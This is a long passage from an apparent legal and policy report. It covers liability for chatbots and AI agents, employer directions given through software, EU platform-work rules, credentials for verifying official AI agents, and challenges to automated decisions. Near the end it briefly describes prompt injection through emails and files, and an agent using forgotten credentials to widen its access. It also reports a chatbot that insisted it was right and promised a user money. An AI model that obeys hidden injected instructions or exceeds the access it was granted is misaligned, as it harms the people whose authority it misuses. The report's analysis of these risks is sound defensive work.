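DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no similar US ruling by June. In *Smith v Substack* (2024), a federal magistrate judge in California rejected a claim over a support chatbot's assurances but did not rule out such claims in general, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* (2024). California's legislature has since addressed the argument that Rivers found remarkable. Under *California Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified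 or used an AI system can't defend a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame.

A Chinese court ruled that a chatbot's promise to pay a user was not an offer from its provider (Li, 2026, *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*). In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked an AI platform about a university, and it gave the wrong location for the main campus. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that AI cannot make a legally recognised expression of intent, and noted that the provider had warned users about mistakes.

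Liang would probably have lost under the law of apparent authority too, because nobody could reasonably think a company had authorised its chatbot to promise 100,000 yuan if it got a campus address wrong. The chatbot was also general-purpose, whereas Air Canada's was for answering questions about the airline. But the Hangzhou court's reasoning is broader than it needed to be. If nothing an AI writes can express its provider's intent, a shop could disown a refund that its agent had offered. Chinese courts don't have to follow the judgment, and another court might well treat a shop's agent differently.

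### Statutes on contracts made by software

In *State Farm v Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer had mistakenly reinstated a lapsed car insurance policy for a period that included an accident. A US federal appeals court held that the company had to pay, because a computer does only what people have told it to do. That reasoning fits a program with fixed rules better than it fits an AI agent.

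Statutes now govern many of the same issues without depending on how the software works. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which every US state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that acts independently, without a person reviewing what it does. Such an agent can make a contract with a person or another agent, even if nobody at the company knew about it. The federal E-Sign Act (2000) contains a similar rule, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Under the Uniform Act, a person who presses the wrong button can often undo the mistake if the system gave them no chance to correct it and they act promptly.

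These statutes establish that a contract doesn't fail merely because software made it, but they mostly leave open what happens when the software makes a contract nobody wanted. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, which drafts model statutes for countries to copy, tried to fill this gap with its *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An optional provision prevents the other party from relying on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known this.

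Under that provision, the dealer would not have to sell the Tahoe for a dollar. A passenger told that they had 90 days to request a refund could still rely on the answer, because airlines do make rules like that. The model law has no force in a country until the legislature there adopts it, but its test is sensible, and judges could use it before then.

### *Amazon v Perplexity*

Customers use agents too, and Amazon has tried to keep one off its website. Comet, a browser made by the American AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can shop online for its user. Amazon wrote to Perplexity telling it to stop, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law that applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation.

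On 9 March 2026 District Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stop using AI agents on Amazon's systems and to destroy the data they had collected. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on an earlier ruling against Power Ventures, which had kept accessing Facebook for its users after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

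On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the order aside. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win because the person using the browser, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The assistant could not be the "whoever" in the statute either, because it "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity's position, quotes these words and the court's remark that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility for AI agents. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reasons, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

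The ruling interprets one statute on the facts of one product, so it is narrower than "agents are tools" suggests. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) calls it the first federal appeals ruling on agentic AI under that law. The case went back to the district court, and the ruling doesn't decide whether Amazon could succeed on other grounds. Amazon can also still try to enforce its terms of use against its own customers. A shop may therefore be able to ban AI agents as a condition of having an account, even if breaking that condition isn't hacking.

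The Hamm court's reasoning is a good reply to any company that uses the ruling to argue that a customer who types a question into its chatbot is the user, and so responsible for the answer. The company chose the chatbot, set its limits and could change its answers, while the customer could only ask questions.

### Directions from an employer's software

A private company's orders have legal force at work. British and Australian courts treat every employment contract as including a duty to follow the employer's lawful and reasonable directions. Most private employers in the United States can dismiss staff without giving a reason, so American courts have less need to ask whether an order was reasonable.

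A direction to a worker must be lawful and within the scope of the job. In *Morrish v Henlys* (1973), a British court held that an employer had unfairly dismissed a driver who refused to go along with false entries in its fuel records. A direction can also be unreasonable because of its effect on a particular worker. In *Ottoman Bank v Chakarian* (1930), a bank dismissed an Armenian employee who refused to stay at its Constantinople branch, where his life was in danger. The judges held that he had been entitled to refuse.

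An employee generally can't refuse an order just because it came from an app. The employment contract gives the employer the power to give orders, and the employer can do so through a manager, a posted rota or an AI agent, just as factories have long used bells. Some traffic laws, by contrast, name the officials who may direct drivers, so drivers don't have to obey a robot.

Software makes unreasonable orders more likely. A scheduling agent may send a care worker across town with 15 minutes between visits, or give a father a night shift after his manager agreed he would never work nights. The lack of a record of that agreement in the software doesn't make the order more reasonable. The worker still needs to tell someone at the company, since an employer can usually argue that it would have changed the order if it had known.

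How the employer introduced the software may matter as well. In 2021 Australia's Fair Work Commission found that the mining company BHP's order for workers at its Mt Arthur coal mine to be vaccinated against COVID-19 was lawful but not reasonable, largely because the company had not consulted them properly. An employer that starts using software to direct its staff without consulting them could face the same objection.

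British courts also examine the employer's reasoning when a contract lets it decide something that affects an employee, such as a bonus. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), the company concluded that a ship's engineer who disappeared at sea had killed himself, and it refused to pay his widow a death benefit. The UK Supreme Court held that the company lacked good enough evidence for this conclusion. An employer would find it hard to defend a bonus cut made by software for reasons that nobody at the company can explain.

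### Refusing dangerous work, and dismissal

Many countries protect workers who refuse an order because it is dangerous. In *Whirlpool v Marshall* (1980), two maintenance workers in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen above the factory floor. A colleague had fallen through it to his death less than two weeks earlier. Their foreman sent them home without pay, and the company put reprimands on their files. The US Supreme Court upheld the regulation that protected them. It covers workers who reasonably fear death or serious injury and have no time for a less drastic option, such as getting help from a safety inspector.

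British law protects employees who leave or refuse to return to work because they reasonably believe there is serious and imminent danger. Dismissing them for it is automatically unfair. This protection depends on what the worker reasonably believed, so it can apply even if an AI system rated the task as safe. For example, a worker who sees that a machine's guard is missing has better evidence than software that can't detect this.

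Australian workers who stop unsafe work must tell the employer as soon as they can and remain available for other suitable work. An employer that has replaced its supervisors with an app should make sure a person receives these reports. Otherwise, the app may record the worker as idle and assign the same task to someone else.

A worker can be dismissed for refusing a lawful and reasonable order that poses no danger, though one refusal is often not enough. In *Laws v London Chronicle* (1959), a newspaper dismissed an employee on the spot for following her manager out of a meeting after the managing director told her to stay. The Court of Appeal held that a single act of disobedience justifies instant dismissal only if it shows that the employee is rejecting the contract. British employees who have worked long enough to claim unfair dismissal (two years, falling to six months in January 2027)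 can also expect the employer to investigate and hear their side. An employer that dismisses someone solely because a log shows they declined 14 tasks, without finding out why, is likely to lose the claim.

### The Platform Work Directive

Most people who drive or deliver through apps are legally self-employed and can in theory turn down any job, but the app may penalize them for it. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that drivers in about a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch they accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings. In the group's survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and the companies later cleared nearly half of those workers. Such a survey may attract workers with a grievance, but the high rate of reversals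 is hard to explain if someone had checked the cases first.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) covers about 43 million people who work through apps. It requires countries to presume that people are employees if the platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Its rules on software also protect people who really are self-employed.

| Decision | Can software make it alone? | What the worker can ask for |
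|---|---|---|
| Offering a job or setting its price | Generally yes | An explanation and a review |
| Refusing to pay for a job | Not expressly forbidden | Also written reasons, by the day the decision takes effect |
| Restricting, suspending or closing an account | No, a human must decide | Also written reasons, by the day the decision takes effect |

The ban also covers other decisions that would harm a worker as much, so a platform could not avoid it by leaving an account open but sending it no work. Platforms must answer a request for review within two weeks. If a decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Platforms must also give workers a person to discuss the decision with. The people who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and platforms may not punish them for doing so. Without that protection,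 supervisors would have good reason to approve whatever the software proposed.

The directive doesn't set a minimum time for the human to spend on a case, so it has the same weakness as Germany's rule on automated official orders.

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the 2 December 2026 deadline to put the directive into national law, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli reported the day before the deadline that Germany and Denmark had not published a draft. Unions fear that some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing protections, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*.

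The delay matters because a directive binds governments, so a courier in Berlin normally can't enforce it against a private platform until Germany passes a law. German courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and a worker who loses money because of the delay may be able to sue the government.

General data protection law already limits decisions made entirely by software. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator used it to fine Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings with no human involvement, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator. CNIL had received the complaint from more than 170 drivers in 2020. Uber rejected the decision and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and that it would appeal (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating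 driver suspensions*).

A self-employed courier has to follow a platform's orders only as far as the contract requires. A courier who is an employee gets the minimum wage and sick pay, but must also follow the employer's lawful and reasonable directions. This is probably a good exchange for couriers who could never afford to refuse a job anyway.

### Rules in American states and Australia

American states have mostly regulated particular uses of software. California's warehouse quota law, in force since 2022, requires large warehouses to give workers a written description of any quota they must meet. Workers don't have to meet a quota that would stop them from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules, and the employer can't punish them for missing it. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed similar laws. In 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing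 to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed and denied using fixed quotas.

Since January 2026, employers in Illinois have had to tell workers when they use AI in decisions about hiring, discipline or dismissal. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 to stop employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October.

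Australia protects some platform workers who are not employees. Since February 2025, those who have worked regularly through a platform for at least six months can ask the Fair Work Commission to overturn an unfair deactivation. The commission can order the platform to restore the account. Under a government code, platforms should warn workers, give reasons and let them respond before deactivating them, with exceptions for serious misconduct. In 2026, New South Wales amended its workplace safety law to make businesses responsible for the risks of allocating work by software, including excessive workloads and unreasonable performance targets.

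## How a person can check that an instruction is genuine and authorised

A courier normally knows which app belongs to the platform, but someone who gets a text about unpaid tax first has to work out whether the tax office sent it. They may miss the deadline to appeal if they ignore a genuine notice, or lose their savings if they obey a fake one. Paying an impostor doesn't settle a real tax debt. The impostor has no apparent authority, because the tax office did nothing to make them look like its representative.

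### Fake officials

People in the United States reported losing about $920 million to government impersonators in 2025, up from $789 million in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. Reports of these scams rose 40%, partly because of fake texts about unpaid road tolls that threatened late fees or loss of vehicle registration, according to an FTC alert.

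The FBI collects its own complaints about internet crime. It received 32,424 about government impersonation in 2025, up from 17,367, and reported losses rose from $406 million to $798 million, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The average loss per complaint changed little, from about $23,400 to $24,600, so nearly all the growth in losses came from the larger number of complaints. Some victims probably reported to both agencies and many to neither, so adding the two totals would not give the true cost.

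It is harder to say how much of this impersonation involves AI. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reported that the FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time in 2025 and found 22,364, with losses of $893 million. But $632 million of that was investment fraud, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, so the total doesn't show how much people lost to fake officials. The FBI also thinks the figure may be too low, and victims often can't tell whether a voice was synthetic. MeriTalk reported that impersonators had used AI-generated voice messages, supposedly from senior US officials, to get into people's personal accounts.

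Government Executive's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026) noted that these scams exploit the authority and urgency people associate with institutions. Genuine official messages also rely on authority and urgency, so a tax office makes fake texts harder to spot when its own agent sends texts with 48-hour deadlines.

### Four questions about the sender

Whether a message is genuine and authorised depends on four questions: who sent it, whether the sender acts for the principal, whether the instruction is within the sender's powers, and whether those powers are still in force. A sender can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, a tax officer who tells a taxpayer to pay into the officer's own bank account is a real employee giving an order outside their powers. If the tax office has dismissed the officer, none of their orders count.

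| Question | How people check a human official | What is missing with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent this? | Face, uniform, identity card | A phone number, an email address and a voice are often all there is, and fraudsters can fake them |
| Does the sender act for the principal? | A call to the office that issued the card | Staff may have no list of the office's agents |
| Is the instruction within the sender's powers? | The statute, or a document such as a court warrant | The limits are in software settings that outsiders can't see |
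| Are the powers still in force? | The card's expiry date, or the same call to the office | The office may have replaced the agent that morning |

British law already separates some of these questions for bailiffs, who collect debts by seizing goods. On request, a bailiff must show evidence of both identity and authority to enter the premises. A genuine bailiff at the wrong house could prove their identity but not their authority to enter.

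The traditional checks are not very good, because few people know what a real police identity card looks like and anyone can buy something close to a uniform. But a fake official has to visit one house at a time and may get arrested, whereas a fake AI agent can contact thousands of people in an hour from another country. Asking an agent whether it is real doesn't help, because a fake would also say yes.

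### Digital signatures

A digital signature lets anyone check that a message came from the holder of a particular secret and that nobody has changed it since. The sender has two linked numbers called keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. To sign a message, software reduces it to a short number called a hash, then uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The recipient's software uses the public key to turn the signature back into a hash, and checks that this matches the hash of the message it received.

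A simplified example of RSA, a widely used method, shows how this works. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, the private key is 7 and the message's hash is 4.

- To sign, the sender calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
- To check, the recipient calculates 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the hash.

If a fraudster changes the message so that its hash becomes 5, the signature still produces 4, so the check fails. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long, and agencies would have to replace the method if someone found a quick way to factor numbers that large.

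The recipient still needs to know whose public key it is. They can find out from a certificate, which is a signed statement by a trusted organisation that the key belongs to, for example, the tax agency. Web browsers check certificates whenever someone opens a secure website.

### Delegation credentials

The same technique can record what an agent may do. In a delegation credential, the principal signs a statement that names the agent, its permitted acts, its limits and the credential's expiry date.

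*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a credential for a person who sends an AI agent to do something for them online, such as book a flight. One digital document identifies the person and another identifies the agent. A third, which the person signs, refers to the other two and authorises the agent to act. It can include the purpose, the limits, an expiry time and an address where others can check whether the person has cancelled it. The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, existing protocols that let people log in to one site with an account from another, or let one app read another's calendar. For an official instruction, the agency would sign the delegation and a member of the public would check it.

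An agent would have to show its credential to everyone it contacts, so a fraudster could easily get a copy. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US standards agency NIST, warns about credentials that work for whoever holds them. The safer design puts the agent's public key in the credential and has the agent sign every message with the matching private key, so a copied credential is useless without that private key.

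### A tax agent that may request documents but not impose fines

Suppose a tax agency issues this credential to one of its agents.

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | The tax agency |
| Agent | Document agent 4417, with its public key |
| Permitted acts | Asking taxpayers for bank statements and invoices |
| Limits | At most 12 months of records, with at least 30 days to reply |
| Forbidden acts | Imposing fines, taking payments |
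| Valid | 1 October to 31 December 2026 |
| Cancellations | A list on the agency's website |

On 9 November, agent 4417 sends a taxpayer a message asking for her bank statements for April to June by 14 December. The agent also tells her that she has been fined £300 for filing late. An app on her phone checks whether the message is genuine and authorised.

To check who sent the message, the app tests its signature against the public key in the credential. They match, so the message came from whoever holds agent 4417's private key, and nobody has altered it.

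To check whether the sender acts for the agency, the app tests the signature on the credential against the agency's own public key. This signature also matches, so the agency did appoint this agent.

A person can check whether the instruction is within the agent's powers. The agent asked for three months of bank statements and allowed 35 days, which is within its limits. The fine is outside them, so the app should show the request as authorised and the fine as unauthorised.

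*Are the powers still in force?* The date falls within the period of validity, and agent 4417 is not on the list of cancellations.

The taxpayer now has good reason to treat the request as the agency's own. She shouldn't pay the fine based on this message, but she should ask the agency about it, because an officer may have imposed a fine separately. If the agent had only warned her that late filers can be fined, the credential would not have needed to cover the warning, because it would have been information.

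A signed credential shows what the agency allowed, which may be more than the law allows. It would not have made the port manager's suspensions in *Barnard* valid.

The check on the agent's powers is the hardest to automate. Software can compare "three months of bank statements" with a list of permitted requests, but it may miss a penalty hinted at in a paragraph of polite prose. South and colleagues consider limits written in ordinary language too ambiguous to rely on alone and prefer structured lists. Such lists work better for naming files than for describing open-ended tasks. The agency could attach a coded version of each demand, but the law would have to settle which version counts if, for example, the code mentioned only bank statements and the prose mentioned a fine.

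Cancellation also takes time. If a thief copied the agent's private key on 5 November and the agency noticed on 10 November, a fake message sent on 9 November would pass every check. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent's authority against the organisation's current records each time the agent acts, and deducting each act from a running total, so that an agent allowed to send 500 requests could not send a 501st. This would limit what a thief could do, but the agency would still have to notice the theft.

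### Agent identifiers and technical standards

Researchers proposed identifiers for AI agents before most governments used such agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) described labels that would link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. Chan (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, suggested giving an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and thought identifiers were most warranted where AI makes financial transactions or contacts people. If a tax office ran thousands of copies of one agent, separate identifiers would let a taxpayer ask about the copy that wrote to her. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) added that identifiers would help investigators respond to incidents, but that criminals could steal them or use them to target particular agents.

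Companies have begun to issue identifiers, but each platform uses its own format, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026). There is no public register where someone could look up the number on a text message.

NIST's work on agent identity is at an early stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined a possible project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and asked for comments. More than 600 responses arrived, according to Identiverse's conference session description, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which also mentions a planned demonstration. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists it as seeking comments, including on its scope. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidance on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that let software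 into an account. In October, it published a post on designing identity systems for agents (Booth, 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*).

The OpenID Foundation, the non-profit body behind OpenID Connect, published a white paper on the subject in October 2025. Its authorisation working group approved two drafts in June 2026, one of which covers actions that first need someone's approval (OpenID Foundation, 2026). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a more ambitious draft called AIMS. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIMS was still its authors' own proposal in August. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that an IETF working group had taken it up by December, and also identifies two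 unrelated proposals both called AAuth. In China, a national standards committee has produced texts on identity codes for agents and on managing their identities, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites.

Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and concluded that no standard, or combination of standards, covers the whole problem. Existing tools work reasonably well inside one organisation, but an official instruction to a member of the public always goes outside the organisation that issued it. Between organisations, the software that receives a credential may not be able to interpret the limits written in it, and cancelling an agent's powers in one organisation does not cancel them in another.

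Most of this work also protects organisations from other people's agents. Visa has a scheme that lets shops verify a customer's agent, and Google has one that keeps a signed record of a customer's approval of a payment. Some commercial products give an agent a credential for a single task and withdraw it afterwards, but *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that this proves to the other side only the agent's identity and technical access. A contract still has to settle the scope of the agent's authority and who pays if the agent exceeds it, and a taxpayer has no such contract with the tax office.

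### Electronic seals in the European Union

The EU has had a system for checking official documents since 2016, though it was not designed for AI agents. Under the eIDAS Regulation, an organisation can put an electronic seal on a document, much as a person would sign it. Courts must presume that a document with a qualified seal, the strictest kind, comes from the body named and has not been altered.

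Spain's 2015 law on public administration lets a public body sign automated decisions with a seal or print a verification code on them. The recipient can enter the code on the body's website to see the original. The body must also name in advance who is responsible for programming and supervising the system and who answers for its decisions if someone challenges them. French tax notices carry a barcode containing a digital signature, so a landlord, for example, can check that a prospective tenant hasn't changed the income figures.

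EU countries have until late December 2026 to offer their residents a digital identity wallet, an app for storing and sharing official documents. Organisations that want data from a wallet must register and list the data they intend to request, and may not ask for anything else. This comes close to letting a person check an agent's powers, but it covers only requests for data and applies to the organisation as a whole rather than to each agent.

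A seal identifies the agency but not the agent or its limits. That may be enough if the agency applies the seal carefully, for example by keeping the sealing key away from the agent and using separate software with fixed rules. The software would seal a request for documents but refuse to seal a fine. Recipients would then have to check only the seal. They would be trusting the agency to enforce its own limits, but an agency that can't do that is unlikely to issue accurate credentials either. For the general public, this seems better than asking everyone to examine an agent's permissions.

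### What a valid credential can't prove

Robodebt letters would have passed all four checks, even though the debts were unlawful. The department had sent the letters, its software was doing what the department had set it up to do, and the scheme was still running. Verification shows that an instruction comes from an agent its principal has authorised, but a tax bill with a valid signature can still be wrong. Verification also reveals little about how often the agent makes mistakes, which is why *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* treats reliability separately from identity.

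An attacker can also influence a genuine agent by hiding instructions in the emails and uploaded files it reads, a technique called prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a way around authorisation, because the attacker uses authority that someone else gave the agent. The resulting message would still carry a valid signature. Strict limits on an agent's powers help, since an agent that can't impose fines can't be tricked into imposing a valid one, but an attacker could still make it send authorised requests to the wrong people.

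An agent can exceed its task even if no one has attacked it. According to the NIST post, an agent pursuing a broad goal may try unexpected routes and use forgotten credentials to gain more access. If it found a credential that allowed it to issue fines, a check on its powers would wrongly show that it was authorised to do so.

Genuine messages can fail the checks too. During the US government shutdown of 2018–19, more than 80 certificates for government websites expired, so browsers warned visitors away from real federal sites. Government staff sent the notices that ended the NEH grants from an address outside the agency, so the notices looked like forgeries.

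### Who should have to check

There are good reasons to put most of the burden of checking on the agency. It knows which messages it has sent, it saves money by using agents, and it can build one checking service for everybody so that recipients don't each have to work it out alone. But an agency never sees the fakes, so recipients will always have to do some checking, and an app that shows too many warnings won't help them. The NIST post notes that people who receive constant approval requests start to approve them without reading.

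An app is also useless to someone without a smartphone, and hard to use for many people with poor sight or dementia. Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, compared with $4.6 billion for people in their thirties and forties, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans. The gap partly reflects older people's larger savings, so it doesn't prove that they are easier to fool.

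Calling the office is the simplest check, and the FTC advises people to use a number they already know is real, never the one in the message. That number can be hard to find safely, because scammers also reach people through search engine results. British banks have partly solved this with an easily remembered number, 159, that connects customers to most of the main banks. A tax or benefits office could set up a similar number.

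Calling the office to check an instruction works only if whoever answers can see what the agent sent and what it was allowed to send. Offices that use agents because they are short of staff may also have long queues. If another AI agent answers and reads from the same record, it can confirm that the office sent the message, but it is a poor check on whether the office should have sent it. Deaf people need a way to check in writing.

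Confirmation by letter reaches people who are offline, and they can show the letter to a relative or an adviser. Fraudsters can forge letters, but printing and posting thousands of them costs more than sending texts, and a digitally signed barcode would let a library or advice centre check a letter in seconds. Post is slow, though, and letters can fail to reach people who have moved, as happened to some Robodebt recipients. Blind people may need another format.

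Slow post matters less if the time to reply is counted from the letter's expected arrival. An agency could let people choose paper and set deadlines this way, at least for any instruction that could cost them money. This would delay a request for bank statements by a week or two. In an emergency, such as suspected fraud in progress, a human official could order a faster response and be available to confirm the order.

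British payment rules already make allowances for people who find checking difficult. Since October 2024, banks and payment firms have generally had to refund customers whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer within the UK, up to £85,000. They can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves. The rules cover people who pay a fake tax officer, but not people who lose a benefit because they mistook a genuine message for a scam.

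## How a person can contest an automated decision

An instruction can be wrong even when its sender passes every check. Suppose a benefits office stops a woman's payments because its software flagged her as living with a partner. The man in its records is the previous tenant, who never gave his bank his new address. The letter is genuine and the office has the power to stop payments, so under the presumption of validity the decision remains in force until she gets somebody to change it.

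### Six steps to a corrected decision

The table lists what she needs, in the order she will need it.

| Step | What she needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | To learn that software made the decision | She assumes an official studied her file and doesn't suspect a data error |
| Reasons | "Our records show a Mr Hall at your address", not "your circumstances have changed" | She has nothing specific to deny |
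| Evidence | The record itself, with its date and source | She can't show that it describes the previous tenant |
| Human review | A person with the information, time and power to change the result | The software checks the same record and gives the same answer |
| Suspension | Payments that continue until the review ends | She may win after five months but lose her home after two |
| Correction for everyone | A search for other people affected by the same fault | She gets her money back, but other people with a former tenant on file do not |

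A weakness in one step can make the others less useful. A reviewer who sees only the words "partner at address" has no more information than the software had, and reasons are of little use if they arrive after the appeal deadline. The office also has more reason to finish a review if payments continue in the meantime, because delay saves it money once they have stopped.

Most people never contest an automated decision. Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of US health insurance for older people, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023, according to the health research organisation KFF. Patients and doctors appealed against about 12% of the refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and software probably made only some of the refusals. But the figures suggest that a low number of appeals is poor evidence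 that decisions are right. Michigan's fraud findings also suggest this, since the state reversed most of the ones that nobody had appealed.

### Rights in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes them necessary, or a law authorises them with suitable safeguards. If it relies on consent or a contract, it must let the person speak to a human, give their view and contest the decision. The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

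The word "solely" creates a loophole. A lender can say that its employee made the decision, while the company that supplied the credit score can say that it only did a calculation. The EU's Court of Justice closed much of this loophole in the *SCHUFA* case on 7 December 2023. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a benefits office whose staff nearly always follow a risk score, although courts will have to decide how much reliance is enough.

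In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of which of her data the credit check had used and how. Sending her a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it has to show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

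Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person has a separate right to ask for a clear explanation of the main elements of a decision that seriously affected them, and of the role a high-risk AI system played in it. High-risk systems include those that public bodies use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the organisation that used the system has to answer, not the company that built it, and that the right also covers decisions in which a human took part.

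It is less clear when this right takes effect. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of its rules on high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards companies need for compliance were late, according to a timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. The amending text from the Council of the EU (2026) postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter until 2 December 2027 for systems such as those that assess benefit claims. It does not mention Article 86, which is in a different chapter, so the right to an explanation appears to have applied since the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so an organisation could argue that until December 2027 it has no high-risk system to explain.

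The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide their case has also been postponed. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) lists it as in force with a grace period. For the next year, people may therefore have a right to an explanation of the system's role even though nobody has to tell them it was used, unless the decision was fully automated and the GDPR's duty to inform applies. The Act will generally cover a high-risk system already in use by December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly, but public bodies must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

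### The United Kingdom, the United States and Australia

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, an organisation may generally make significant decisions by software alone if it provides safeguards: it must tell people about the decision, let them respond, and give them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restriction remains for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as medical records. A decision counts as fully automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so an organisation should not be able to avoid the safeguards by having an official click "approve" without looking at the case.

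The change matters more for companies than for the benefits office, because section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 already authorised computers to decide benefit claims. Benefits law also entitles claimants to a written explanation of any decision they can appeal, as the barristers' magazine Counsel notes. It is harder for claimants to find out about the software. A minister told Parliament in March 2025 that the Department for Work and Pensions had deployed 58 automations, which had handled 44.46 million claims. A register kept by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, covers different things from the minister's count, but by that September it listed only nine automated tools used in welfare and rated six of them as having low transparency.

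In the United States, the main protection is the constitutional right to due process. In *Goldberg v Kelly* (1970), New York had stopped people's welfare payments and offered them a hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court held that the hearing had to come first, because someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while they waited. Recipients were entitled to notice with detailed reasons, a chance to question witnesses against them, and an impartial decision-maker who relied only on the evidence at the hearing. These protections cover most of the six steps, including suspension.

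The court soon limited the rule. In *Mathews v Eldridge* (1976), it let the government stop disability benefits before a hearing, and told judges to weigh three factors:

- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of a mistake under the current procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

Error rates bear directly on the second factor. A person who could show that most of a program's fraud findings were wrong would have a strong argument for a hearing before the state takes any money. But agencies seldom publish error rates, and a person can learn little about them from a single case.

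Secret formulas can also violate due process. Houston's school district used a private company's software to score teachers and planned to dismiss those with low scores. Neither the teachers nor the district could check the calculation, because the company kept its code secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial, and the district later settled. Such cases are a fairly small part of AI litigation. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of federal court opinions, found that 11.4% of the relevant opinions concerned predictive and decision-making systems.

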